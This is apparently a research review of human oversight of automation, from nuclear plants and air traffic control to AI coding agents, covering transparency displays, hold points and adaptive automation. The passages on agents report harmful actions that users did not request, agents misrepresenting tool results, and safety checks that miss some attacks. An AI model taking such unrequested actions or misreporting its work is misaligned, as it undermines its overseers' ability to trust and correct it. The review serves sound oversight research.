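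Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. An interface that recorded only whether people were active would have counted much of this activity as supervision.

As in the plant experiments at Halden and in Idaho, people seem to have done better when the automation's behaviour revealed the problem. The participants' misplaced confidence is another reason to be wary of self-ratings such as SART.

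*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with important consequences even when they had a detailed list of the agent's steps with summaries in between.

Other experiments test what people know about the finished product. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked participants to find them. Participants finished 20% faster on average and found 11% more errors when they worked on their own code.

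Participants wrote programs much faster with the chatbot, so the extra time spent checking may sometimes be worth it. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The programs were short and participants had to request and insert the code themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about an agent that changes dozens of files at once.

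In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a version of noughts and crosses using either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that gave only high-level help with syntax. People who used the agent were more productive but understood their own code less well. Among the agent users, beginners handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so a manager who looked only at the finished game could not tell who would be able to repair it.

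Both groups had help from AI, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. But the agent made more of the choices and also combined more of the steps, so the study, like the earlier experiments, doesn't separate the effects of automation and bundling.

The wider evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 52 developers in which those who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated writing the code. Another experiment, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension. In a third, with 15 people, an assistant improved performance but not comprehension, though people who frequently checked its work understood more.

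### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents undermine the oversight they rely on. Users have to pursue their own goal, judge each action and keep track of a long plan at the same time. The agent produces material faster than they can read it, so they approve requests out of habit. Over time, they also lose practice in the work they are supposed to judge.

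This extends Bainbridge's argument about skill and the out-of-the-loop problem to language-model agents. Much of the evidence, however, comes from people doing something else:

| Evidence they cite | What the researchers measured or recorded | What Mitchell and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| A study of essay writing with ChatGPT | Weaker connectivity between brain areas in people using the chatbot | Extended use of AI may weaken abilities that overseers need |
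| The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Shortcuts that 17 developers described | People will oversee increasingly capable agents poorly |
| Research on chatbots that flatter users | Users preferring and trusting models that agree with them | Training on users' approval could reward weak oversight |

Mitchell and colleagues' last and most original inference is that there is a potential feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because the summary sounds good, and the agent's developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Further training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. Each step is plausible, but they cite no study that tracks an agent and its users through the whole loop.

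The argument also combines short-term decline with loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to catch a dangerous command within one session, but this might be fatigue that a break would cure. A developer who can no longer recognise a bad design after two years of delegation has lost a skill and would need practice to recover it. The experiments on comprehension show something different, since people may understand a particular program poorly without having become worse programmers.

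To show that supervising agents causes a lasting loss in people's ability to find errors, researchers would need to test that ability, randomly assign people to supervise agents or do the work themselves for several months, and then test them again without the agent. They would also need to test both groups after a rest, to avoid mistaking tiredness for lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The second reply is a forecast, and there is some evidence that people do adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, although this does not show that they interrupt at the right moments.

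### Checking outcomes or using automated checks

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without following every step or approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. On this view, a developer can test the finished feature, let software block dangerous actions and save attention for the few decisions that need human judgement.

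Anthropic has largely adopted this approach, making automated checking, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in the users or their tasks may partly explain the gap.

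The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant approval but points out that it still let through 11% of dangerous commands. In tests, the check missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Auto mode can also require the user to take over suddenly. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code may go back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge individual actions after a period of not following the task, when the agent has been trying actions that the check classified as dangerous.

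Checking outcomes works best when someone can define a good result in advance and undo a bad one. A developer can discard faulty code for the online shop, but can't recall customers' addresses once the agent has published them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. That supports reserving human attention for the few irreversible actions, provided the software can identify them.

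Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for properties that do not need human judgement, so the disagreement is only about whether people who no longer follow the routine steps can make the remaining decisions well.

### What rising reliability does to the supervisor

More reliable AI agents probably make people worse supervisors. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Supervisors also get less practice. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

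But poorer supervision does not necessarily mean more harm. If an agent fails with probability *p* and the supervisor catches a share *c* of the failures, the chance of an uncaught failure is *p*(1 − *c*). If a better agent fails *k* times less often and the supervisor catches none of its failures, that chance becomes *p*/*k*, which is lower whenever *k* is greater than 1/(1 − *c*).

If a supervisor who catches 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, stopped catching any, a 14% fall in the agent's failure rate would make up for the loss. For a supervisor who catches 90%, the failure rate would have to fall by more than 90%. Rising reliability is therefore most likely to do harm where people currently supervise well and would stop doing so.

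The calculation is for a single task, and people tend to give better agents more to do. If an agent fails a tenth as often but people use it for 20 times as many tasks, they will have twice as many failures. Larger tasks can also make each failure more serious. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

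The remaining failures may also be harder to catch. An agent that runs tests and corrects its own mistakes will remove many visible errors before anyone sees them, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be silent defects, such as software that lets customers change the delivery address after the parcel has shipped.

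## Tests of showing the operator what the automation is doing

Many of the failures described so far went unnoticed because the automation gave people little sign of them. An obvious remedy is automation transparency, or showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers may also use the term in an almost opposite sense, calling a remote-controlled robot transparent if it responds so smoothly that the operator forgets it is there. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe this as "seeing through" a machine, whereas an operator supervising it needs to "see into" it.

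Wickens suggests that transparency could help operators handle automation failures without the loss of routine performance that comes with a lower degree of automation.

### Three layers of information

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published a widely used model of transparency in 2014. It divides the information into three layers that correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. For the two airliners on crossing tracks, the layers might look like this:

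| Layer | What the software shows the controller | Level of awareness it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and action | It is resolving the conflict by sending one airliner down to 26,000 feet | Perception |
| Reasoning | It checked three remedies against a list of nearby aircraft and chose the one with the least delay | Comprehension |
| Projection and uncertainty | The airliners will pass 1,000 feet apart, and the descent will take 60 to 90 seconds | Projection |

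These layers describe the automation, but the controller also has to understand the traffic. Suppose the software has again failed to account for a third aircraft at 26,000 feet. The goal layer helps, because a controller who remembers that aircraft will recognise the altitude. The reasoning layer helps less, because the controller has to notice that an aircraft is missing from a list. The projection layer is misleading, because it shows a safe descent predicted from the same incomplete data. A controller who sees all three layers could become more confident in a wrong solution.

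Wickens's definition of transparency helps with this problem because it also includes a clear picture of the raw data. Fitri Trapsilawati, Wickens and others tested such a picture in simulated air traffic control. A radar display shows traffic from above, which makes vertical distances hard to see. Software suggested how to resolve each conflict, and 48 people with air traffic control experience could accept or reject its advice. Half of them also had a side view of the traffic. After a long run of correct advice, the software made an error much like the invented one above, recommending a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into conflict with another.

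The side view improved routine performance slightly but helped much more at the first failure, when participants who had it were far more likely to keep the aircraft apart. They also scored higher on SAGAT questions. Some of these questions were about relative altitude, which the side view displays directly, so the improvement might not extend to other knowledge.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each group had at most 24 people, and each person had only one first failure, so the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, such as 50% against 87%. The side view also doesn't explain the software's reasoning, and it would help a controller working by hand, so its success is better evidence for showing operators the situation than for explaining the automation to them.

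### The 2022 review

For their review, van de Merwe and colleagues looked for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work published from 2000 to the start of 2021. Of the 1,575 articles they screened, 17 met their criteria, and the oldest was from 2014. Nine concerned military work, mainly with drones and robots. The others covered cars, aviation, civil defence, robotics and a nuclear plant. Results depended on the participants' task.

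| The participants' job | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Usually more correct decisions, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Improved or unchanged | Usually lower | Usually better |
| Only monitor | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Seldom measured |

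Only nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and the choice of measure could change the result. In one study of a helicopter-and-drone mission, transparency raised SAGAT scores but not SART ratings.

Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. In one of them, the increase came mainly from answers to a question about physical effort, possibly because participants had more text to read. Extra information seems to add little if people can infer it themselves. In an experiment with a simple robot, participants read messages explaining that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Adding that the turn would avoid a collision did not improve their awareness.

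Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the 17 studies reported their statistics too differently. Twelve of the studies used students or other novices. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues did calculate averages. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that it found a large improvement in accuracy, a medium improvement in speed and better situation awareness. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

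### Single components and whole procedures

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the main evidence from professionals. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It included controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and separate screens gave more detail about the controllers and programs. Operators also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

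With this information, crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals. They also rated the work as less complex. In the second experiment, operators rated their situation awareness higher when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when the messages only identified the failed equipment.

In the third experiment, crews supervised an automated cold start-up like the one in the 2009 Halden study. Some crews had dedicated displays showing which part of the sequence was running, what the automation had done, which actions were still to come, and any alerts. Without these displays, crews had to infer the automation's progress from the plant's readings.

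The displays did not improve awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Crews who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often.

Transparency helped professionals when the automation was a valve controller, which performs one subtask, but not when it was an automated start-up, which bundles a great many. This casts some doubt on the earlier prediction that better feedback would repair most of the harm from bundling. However, the experiment did not test that prediction directly, because the start-up automation also took over most of the work.

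The placement of the information, as well as the size of the bundle, could explain the difference. The information about components appeared where operators were already looking, while the start-up displays were separate. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews may not have had enough capacity to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. That would explain why they noticed fewer deviations.

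The crews' role also changed. They operated the plant themselves in the first two experiments but mostly watched in the third, and the review found no clear benefit for people who only monitor. Operators would have known component automation from their own plants, but automation of a complete start-up was probably new to them. The third experiment also used a different measure of situation awareness, though this can't explain the performance results.

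Researchers could test the explanation about separate displays by changing only where the automated start-up's progress appears. Some crews would see each step on a dedicated screen, and others would see it beside the pumps and valves involved. If only the second arrangement improved situation awareness, designers could keep the large bundle of automated steps and change the displays.

### Giving reasons for a recommendation

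Monica Tatasciore, Shayne Loft and colleagues have studied transparency in a series of experiments on choosing uncrewed vehicles. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports the two latest, with 161 students in total. For each mission, participants chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time.

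With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the software gave to each criterion. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle it rated higher on each one and how it had calculated the scores. If the software had not accounted for something, such as rain on the route, the symbol for it was missing from the chart. Participants could detect the error from the display only by comparing the chart with the map.

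In the first experiment, participants accepted 92% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with low transparency. Because the software was right in 80% of missions, the difference amounts to about three more correct decisions per 100 missions. Participants rejected slightly fewer of the wrong recommendations with high transparency, but not significantly so.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their experiments. On average, high transparency led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and greater sensitivity (d′) to whether the advice was right. Sensitivity rose because participants accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the software. Transparency therefore helped mostly when the automation was right, so it does little for an operator whose main job is to catch the automation's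 mistakes.

The side view of air traffic did help people when the advice was wrong, possibly because it showed the traffic independently of the software's conclusions. The vehicle display labelled each option as better or poorer, and participants could read these labels instead of checking the map. But the experiments also differed in the participants' experience and in how often failures occurred.

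The benefits of transparency also seem to depend on practice and individual ability. In both of the latest experiments, high transparency increased acceptance of correct advice only in later blocks of missions. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) link the benefits to how well people can control their attention.

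### Letting people ask for more detail

Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants decide when to see the extra information, expecting that people who asked for it would read it more carefully. Participants asked for it in about 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never did. Decisions were no more accurate with this option than with either fixed display.

In the first experiment, participants asked for more detail when they thought a mission was difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This is a problem for designs that rely on operators to open a summary when they have doubts. When software overlooks a third aircraft, the conflict looks simpler than it is, so the controller has less reason to open the summary.

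### Transparency and the degree of automation

Most transparency experiments add information to a recommendation, so they cannot show whether the information would help people deciding without one. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment that varied information and recommendations separately. Participants received no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and worked both with and without recommendations.

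When the software recommended a choice, participants decided faster and more accurately but were worse at judging whether the system's information was correct. More information sped up decisions and lowered workload, but significantly improved accuracy only when the software also recommended a choice. The researchers concluded that people examined the information more closely when they had no recommendation. This supports the earlier prediction that automating a choice reduces the operator's understanding even if the operator can see everything relevant to it.

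None of these vehicle experiments measured how well people take over a task in progress, since each mission was a new decision. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) comes closer, using simulated air traffic control to study how people detect failures when they use lower- and higher-degree automation together. The combination could help if only the higher-degree automation fails, but could hurt if both fail. For example, a conflict probe could reveal that the software has chosen an occupied altitude. But if the probe relies on the same incomplete traffic data as the software, it would give no warning, which would falsely reassure the controller.

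### Which displays have measured support

Displays of uncertainty, which belong to the third layer of Chen's model, have less support than displays of reasoning. In a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea, Pharmer and colleagues found that showing participants a decision aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help them. Participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when they were told beforehand which factors it considered. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports that information about the software's reasoning helped, but confidence information did not.

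Some experiments found no benefit from transparency. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants used a decision aid to try to identify a hostile ship. Transparency did not change how much information they gathered or how accurate they were. Bond describes an experiment with low, medium and high transparency in which participants became overwhelmed as information increased, while their performance and awareness stayed the same.

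The tested displays differ most in how much they help when something goes wrong:

| Display | Routine work | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side view of air traffic | Slightly better | Much better at the first failure |
| Activity shown beside plant components | Less complex, according to operators | Faster responses and more deviations noticed |
| Separate displays of an automated start-up | No clear change | Fewer deviations noticed |
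| Reasons for a recommendation | Faster, with more correct advice accepted | No more wrong advice rejected |
| Confidence in a recommendation | No overall benefit | No overall benefit |

### When an AI agent explains itself

Designers of the displays in these experiments could show the values that the automation actually used. An AI agent's explanation is more text from a language model, and it may not match what led to the action. The explanation can therefore be fluent and sound sensible but still be wrong, with no sign of the error for the reader.

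Mitchell and colleagues also describe tool hallucination, in which an agent invents a tool, uses a real one with the wrong inputs or misrepresents the tool's results. They cite research finding that work to improve models' reasoning makes tool hallucination worse.

Some of the three layers are easier to check than others. The software around the model can record its actions, so a display of what the agent did need not depend on the agent's own report. In the online shop example, this record would show the change to the fourth file even if the agent's summary left it out. A developer can wait and check a projection against the result, for example by testing whether the warehouse receives the new address. The reasoning is hardest to check, because the record shows that the agent changed the file but not why.

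However, a complete record may be too long to read, and a short plan leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the inputs to a single action. In the online shop, the plan could be sound, but a command could update every customer's address instead of just one customer's.

Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that transparency fails when people have too many items to follow or too little time, and propose changing the amount of detail as conditions change. In their hypothetical example, a pilot works with a software navigator that adds places to visit during a mission. When there are few places, the navigator gives the exact position of each. When there are many, it shows which areas contain the most places and gives an exact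 position only for the next stop.

This approach aggregates reports when the operator is busy. Scali and Macredie suggest training people to use both levels of detail and clearly marking each switch between them, but they had not yet tested the idea. They acknowledge that a more abstract picture loses information. An air traffic controller would lose the details just when the sector was busiest and the controller was perhaps most likely to overlook an aircraft.

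### Passi's objection

Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that people cannot currently oversee agents effectively. One reason is the gap between the user's goal, the agent's plan and what the agent does. In the online shop, a developer who sees that the agent changed a fourth file still has to work out whether the change serves the goal. Passi also argues that agents are hard to observe and that judging their decisions depends on context.

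Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They examine three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. An agent given a goal has some choice in how to pursue it, and a small mistake can spread quickly if the agent works across several systems. Passi and Singh conclude that agents require more than a person in the loop. If so, a better display would not by itself make oversight effective.

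Passi's interviews with developers, conducted with Dhanorkar and colleagues, suggest a partial answer to the objection, because small tasks with their own tests give an agent less room to drift from the goal. Passi's conclusion therefore seems too strong for short tasks with clear tests, though it is more convincing for long tasks whose results are hard to check. Anthropic's view that people need not follow every step also answers part of the objection, but a person or a program still has to recognise when someone should intervene.

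Evidence that a display works may also become outdated. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent with a memory can change from one week to the next even if nobody deliberately updates it. To judge whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers need to know how well it performs. Tatasciore and colleagues knew this because they had set their software to be right 80% of the time. Richard and colleagues left to later research the question of how to test whether people can supervise agents.

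### Proposals still to be tested

Several newer proposals concern what operators should be able to do with the information they are shown. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, worked on requirements for an air traffic control assistant that adjusts to demand while keeping controllers engaged and in charge. Such requirements can guide a design but are not evidence that the design improves awareness.

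For coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues recommend helping users recognise when the evidence they're shown can't support their conclusion. In the online shop, an interface could warn the developer that no test covers a parcel that has already left the warehouse. The software would first have to identify the missing test, which may be as hard as finding the defect.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that people be able to inspect evidence, change a plan, pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. It also argues that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much effort this takes and whether they recover from the error.

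A test using the online shop example could have the agent complete several tasks successfully, then make a harmful change to a file outside its approved plan. Some developers would see only the agent's summary, some a record of its actions compared with the plan, and some both. The researchers would measure how many developers found the change, how long they took and whether they undid it without breaking the rest of the feature. They would also need to include harmless departures from the plan, because a display that led developers to reject every unexpected change would make the agent much less useful.

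## Rules for dividing the work and handing it back

A good display is of little use to operators who have no reason to look at it or can't act on what they see. Designers can address both problems with rules about where a sequence stops, who can change it and when the machine's share of the work changes.

### Where an automated procedure should stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guidance for computer systems that display or carry out a nuclear plant's procedures. The NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2008) calls for hold points so that operators can follow the automation's progress, maintain situation awareness and evaluate decisions at critical points. It gives seven examples, shown here with invented equivalents from air traffic control.

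| Where the procedure should stop | Equivalent for the two airliners |
|---|---|
| The next step carries a caution or warning | A storm warning covers the new route |
| The operator has to make a decision | Two remedies would cause the same delay |
| The operator has to enter something | The software needs to know which altitude a pilot prefers |
| The next action could be risky, and the operator's involvement would significantly reduce the risk | The software is about to send an airliner to a new altitude |
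| A person has to act or check something, perhaps because the computer lacks the information | A pilot has reported turbulence by radio, which the software can't hear |
| A colleague has to check the next step | The airliner will enter another controller's sector |
| The next step could breach the plant's operating limits | The airliners will pass at almost the minimum legal distance |

A hold point reduces risk only if people examine what they are approving, which is the condition in the fourth example. If they approve out of habit, as many users of coding agents seem to do, the hold point delays the work without making it much safer.

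The NRC also wants the operator to choose and start the procedure, although the software may recommend one. Once the procedure is running, the operator should be able to interrupt it easily and go through it one step at a time. An operator who suspects a problem can therefore break a bundled sequence into separate steps, much as a controller can open a play.

NRC staff use this guidance to review designs, but a plant's owner can propose another acceptable method. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, the agency has since closed the 2008 document and incorporated it into its standard plan for reviewing safety reports.

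### What the operator should see at a stop

A longer set of NRC guidelines, from 2020, covers what operators should see at a hold point. The display should show which tasks the automation has finished, which remain, and the information operators need to judge whether the automation should continue. It should also show the valid options, such as letting the automation continue, returning to an earlier task or skipping one, and the result of each.

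The guidelines describe a reactor start-up in which the automation completes one part and stops, the operator checks the result, and the automation begins the next part only when the operator authorises it. In a more automated version, the software checks its own work and stops only if it meets something unexpected. It then has to show what the problem is and what the operator can do about it.

The second version saves time, but it depends on the software detecting the problem. If air traffic software fails to detect a third aircraft at 26,000 feet, it registers nothing unexpected and doesn't stop. A fixed hold point would still give the controller a chance to notice the aircraft.

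The latest edition of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists updates to several chapters, but only general readability and formatting changes to those on procedures and automation.

### Stopping, resuming and reversing

According to the 2020 NRC guidelines, operators should be able to redirect automation, stop it and take over, except when automation is mandatory or the task is beyond human ability. One example is an emergency reactor shutdown that has to happen faster than people can reliably manage.

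The guidelines call for separate, clearly named controls for pausing, cancelling and restarting a sequence, because "stop" could mean any of these. Pausing keeps everything as it is until the operator continues, cancelling erases the latest changes, and restarting discards all the entries and returns to the beginning. An operator who pauses a sequence to deal with something urgent could forget it, so the system should remind operators of any suspended sequence and let them resume it in as few actions as possible.

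Reversing a sequence is harder. The 2008 guidance recommends a simple way to recover from a wrong action, and the 2020 guidelines recommend that any undo function be consistently available. People take more risks when they expect to be able to undo a mistake, so an undo function that sometimes fails may be worse than none.

Operators also can't always undo a command once it has a physical effect. A controller can cancel a message before the software sends it, but once an airliner starts descending, the controller has to issue a new instruction that is safe from the aircraft's current position. A button marked "undo" would be misleading at that point. Where it is safe, designers can limit how quickly a command takes effect to allow more time for corrections.

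The NRC gives two further rules that would have applied to the Patriot incident in which a routine order to prepare the launchers also fired a missile. A command that is harmless in one mode should not cause serious harm in another, and a system should not carry out a blocked action merely because the condition blocking it has changed. Under either rule, making the launchers ready would not have been enough to fire a missile.

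### How well tested the nuclear rules are

The 2008 guidance cites no experiment comparing different places to stop. Most research on computerised procedures compares them with paper. The NRC's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems*, a 2000 review, found that operators using computerised procedures worked faster, had a lower workload and possibly made fewer errors in moving between steps, but even the better-documented studies had weak methods. Analyses using models of human performance showed no clear advantage for computerised procedures, which made data easier to find but generally demanded more attention.

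The guidelines on automation have a similar weakness. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) based the guidelines in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* on general principles and a literature review. Many of the studies they reviewed involved students doing fairly simple tasks, and few examined the design of interfaces for automation.

The Idaho plant experiment offers some support for hold points, because participants who approved each correction responded to faults nearly as well as those working by hand. But the experiment had a hold point at every correction, so it did not test whether a few well-placed ones would work as well.

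### Observable, predictable and directable

Hold points apply to particular moments in a sequence. Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed broader requirements in *Coactive Design* (2014), a method for designing human-robot teams. Each member should be observable, predictable and directable to the extent that others depend on it. This means the others can see the relevant parts of its state, anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own, and influence what it does.

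Operators may miss a problem if they observe only the result of the automation's work. In an NRC example, automation keeps the water in a tank at a set level, and the tank develops a leak. As long as the automation can pump in enough water, the level stays correct and the operators may not know anything is wrong. A display that shows the pump's activity beside the water level could reveal the leak early.

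Predictability requires operators to know what the automation will do in conditions that have not yet arisen. On Asiana flight 214, the display showed that the autothrottle had entered HOLD, but a pilot who believed the autothrottle was always working could not have predicted that it would let the speed keep falling. The NRC recommends telling operators about an automatic mode change both before it happens and when it happens, with enough time to adjust if their own tasks will change.

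Directability requires that operators can adjust what the automation is doing as well as switch it off. For example, a controller who wants a smaller turn should be able to change the turn without taking over the whole manoeuvre. The Boeing 737 crew could disconnect the automation, but it was hard to direct because they could not leave approach mode with ordinary commands.

Meeting these requirements can reduce efficiency. Software that always resolves a conflict by turning the aircraft that is further from the crossing point would be easy to predict, but would sometimes cause longer delays than software that compares every option. Bainbridge accepted a similar loss of efficiency so that operators could follow a computer's decisions.

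A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition won a 2013 virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with an entry it developed using coactive design. The win shows that designers can apply the method to a difficult task, but not how much the method contributed, because nobody entered an otherwise identical system designed without it.

### Changing the machine's share of the work

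Adaptive automation could keep operators involved when they have time and help them when they are busy. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation* and concluded that adaptive systems generally improved performance and people's understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that these systems also helped people recognise and recover from failures.

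Something has to trigger each change, and every trigger has drawbacks:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's command | The operator knows about the change | A very busy operator may not have time to ask for help |
| Poor performance on the task | Help arrives when the operator is struggling | The change can be unexpected and confusing |
| Physical signs, such as brain or heart activity | The system can monitor the operator continuously | Emotions and speech affect the signals, which also differ between people |
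| The number of tasks or targets | It is easy to count | It measures workload only indirectly |

In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Sebok and colleagues tested whether the timing of automated help matters. They measured students' brain activity during a tracking task. One group received help from the automation when these measurements showed a rise in workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, whatever their own workload, and a third received it at random times. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload. Since the second group had the same schedule, the advantage probably came from matching the help to each person's needs.

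Several other experiments don't separate the effects of adaptive automation from those of automation in general. In one, help triggered by physical signs improved the performance of people controlling four drones by 50%, but the researchers compared it only with no help, so permanent help might have worked just as well.

The benefits also depend on which stage of the task the machine takes over. In a simulated air traffic task, students performed better when adaptive automation helped them gather information or carry out actions than when it helped them analyse information or make decisions. This result, like the meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, is a reason to be cautious about automating decisions.

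Results for situation awareness were mixed. One experiment found no difference in awareness between adaptive and fixed automation, although people noticed more changes with the adaptive version. Another found better awareness with adaptive automation but no improvement in detecting targets. In a third, students who had more choice over how much to automate tracked more targets but didn't deal with an unexpected event any faster.

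### The cost of frequent handovers

Each change in the machine's share of the work can interrupt the operator's thinking. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment in which students played Tetris with or without a projection of where the falling block would land. Switching the projection on or off partway through disrupted their play. In another experiment, with a simulated ground robot, changes in automation harmed performance when the workload was high, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to offer help.

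Automation saves time only if it stays on long enough to make up for the time the operator spends readjusting. Suppose it saves the operator 6 seconds of work per minute, and the operator needs 15 seconds to readjust each time it switches on or off. The two readjustments take 30 seconds, so the automation has to stay on for more than five minutes to save any time. If it switches on and off every two minutes, the operator would be better off without it.

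Taylor and colleagues suggest a slight delay before the system responds to a change in workload, so that it does not react to a moment of high demand that is about to pass. Designers could also set a higher workload threshold for switching the help on than for switching it off. Both methods reduce unnecessary switches, but they also delay help or keep it on longer than the operator needs it.

Letting operators change the level of automation themselves avoids surprises. In one drone experiment, students performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level than when their performance triggered the changes, but their workload was higher. In another experiment, students moved a simulated robot arm. Changes could be triggered by the students or by their performance, and the students could override the automatic ones. This combination generally led to better performance and lower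 workload than either trigger alone.

The NRC recommends defining in advance who does what at each level of automation, warning operators of automatic changes in time to override them, and confirming each change after it happens. A companion NRC report found the existing guidance adequate for monitoring adaptive systems and detecting their failures, but insufficient for reviewing the arrangements for dividing work or the triggers for changing them.

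Most of the evidence again comes from students, often controlling simulated drones. Some experiments changed the automation on a fixed schedule, so they tested the effect of switching but not whether an adaptive system chooses good moments to switch.

### Asking the controller earlier

Automation can involve the operator by consulting them, without handing over the whole task. Researchers at Linköping University have worked on an air traffic control workspace in which the automation consults the controller at a chosen time and level of detail. With a hold point at the end of planning, by contrast, the controller can only approve or reject a finished solution.

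For the two airliners, the software could prompt the controller early on for a preference between a turn and a change of altitude. A controller who knows about the third aircraft could then rule out a descent before the software plans one. A later prompt about an exact altitude would take less thought but leave the controller less influence over the plan.

An early question still takes the controller's attention, and it might arrive while they are dealing with something more urgent. The NRC recommends that messages from automation not interrupt other work unless necessary, and that operators choose when to deal with messages that aren't high-priority. It also recommends starting long explanations with a short version and letting people ask for more detail.

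Consultation also won't alert the operator to the third aircraft if the software has missed it, because neither the software's question nor a display of its reasoning would mention that aircraft.

### Rules for supervising AI agents

Several proposals would apply similar rules to AI agents. The first would keep the agent's task state, such as its goal, plan, finished steps and remaining work, in a form the user can edit and undo. In the online shop example, a developer could see that the agent had added a fourth file to its plan, remove that step and restore the earlier version of the file.

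The NRC's warning about undo applies here because the developer can't reverse everything an agent does. For stored information, the NRC recommends delaying destructive actions and requiring a separate action to complete them. An agent could similarly queue outgoing data for the developer to inspect before it leaves the company. This would slow every task that involves outside services, even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

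Intervenability means that a person can step in early enough to change the outcome. A stop button provides only part of this, because if the developer stops the agent after it has edited two of four files, the shop's software may no longer work. The agent would need to stop at a point where the software still runs, or restore the last working version. Saving working versions takes computing time and storage, and gives the developer more versions to track.

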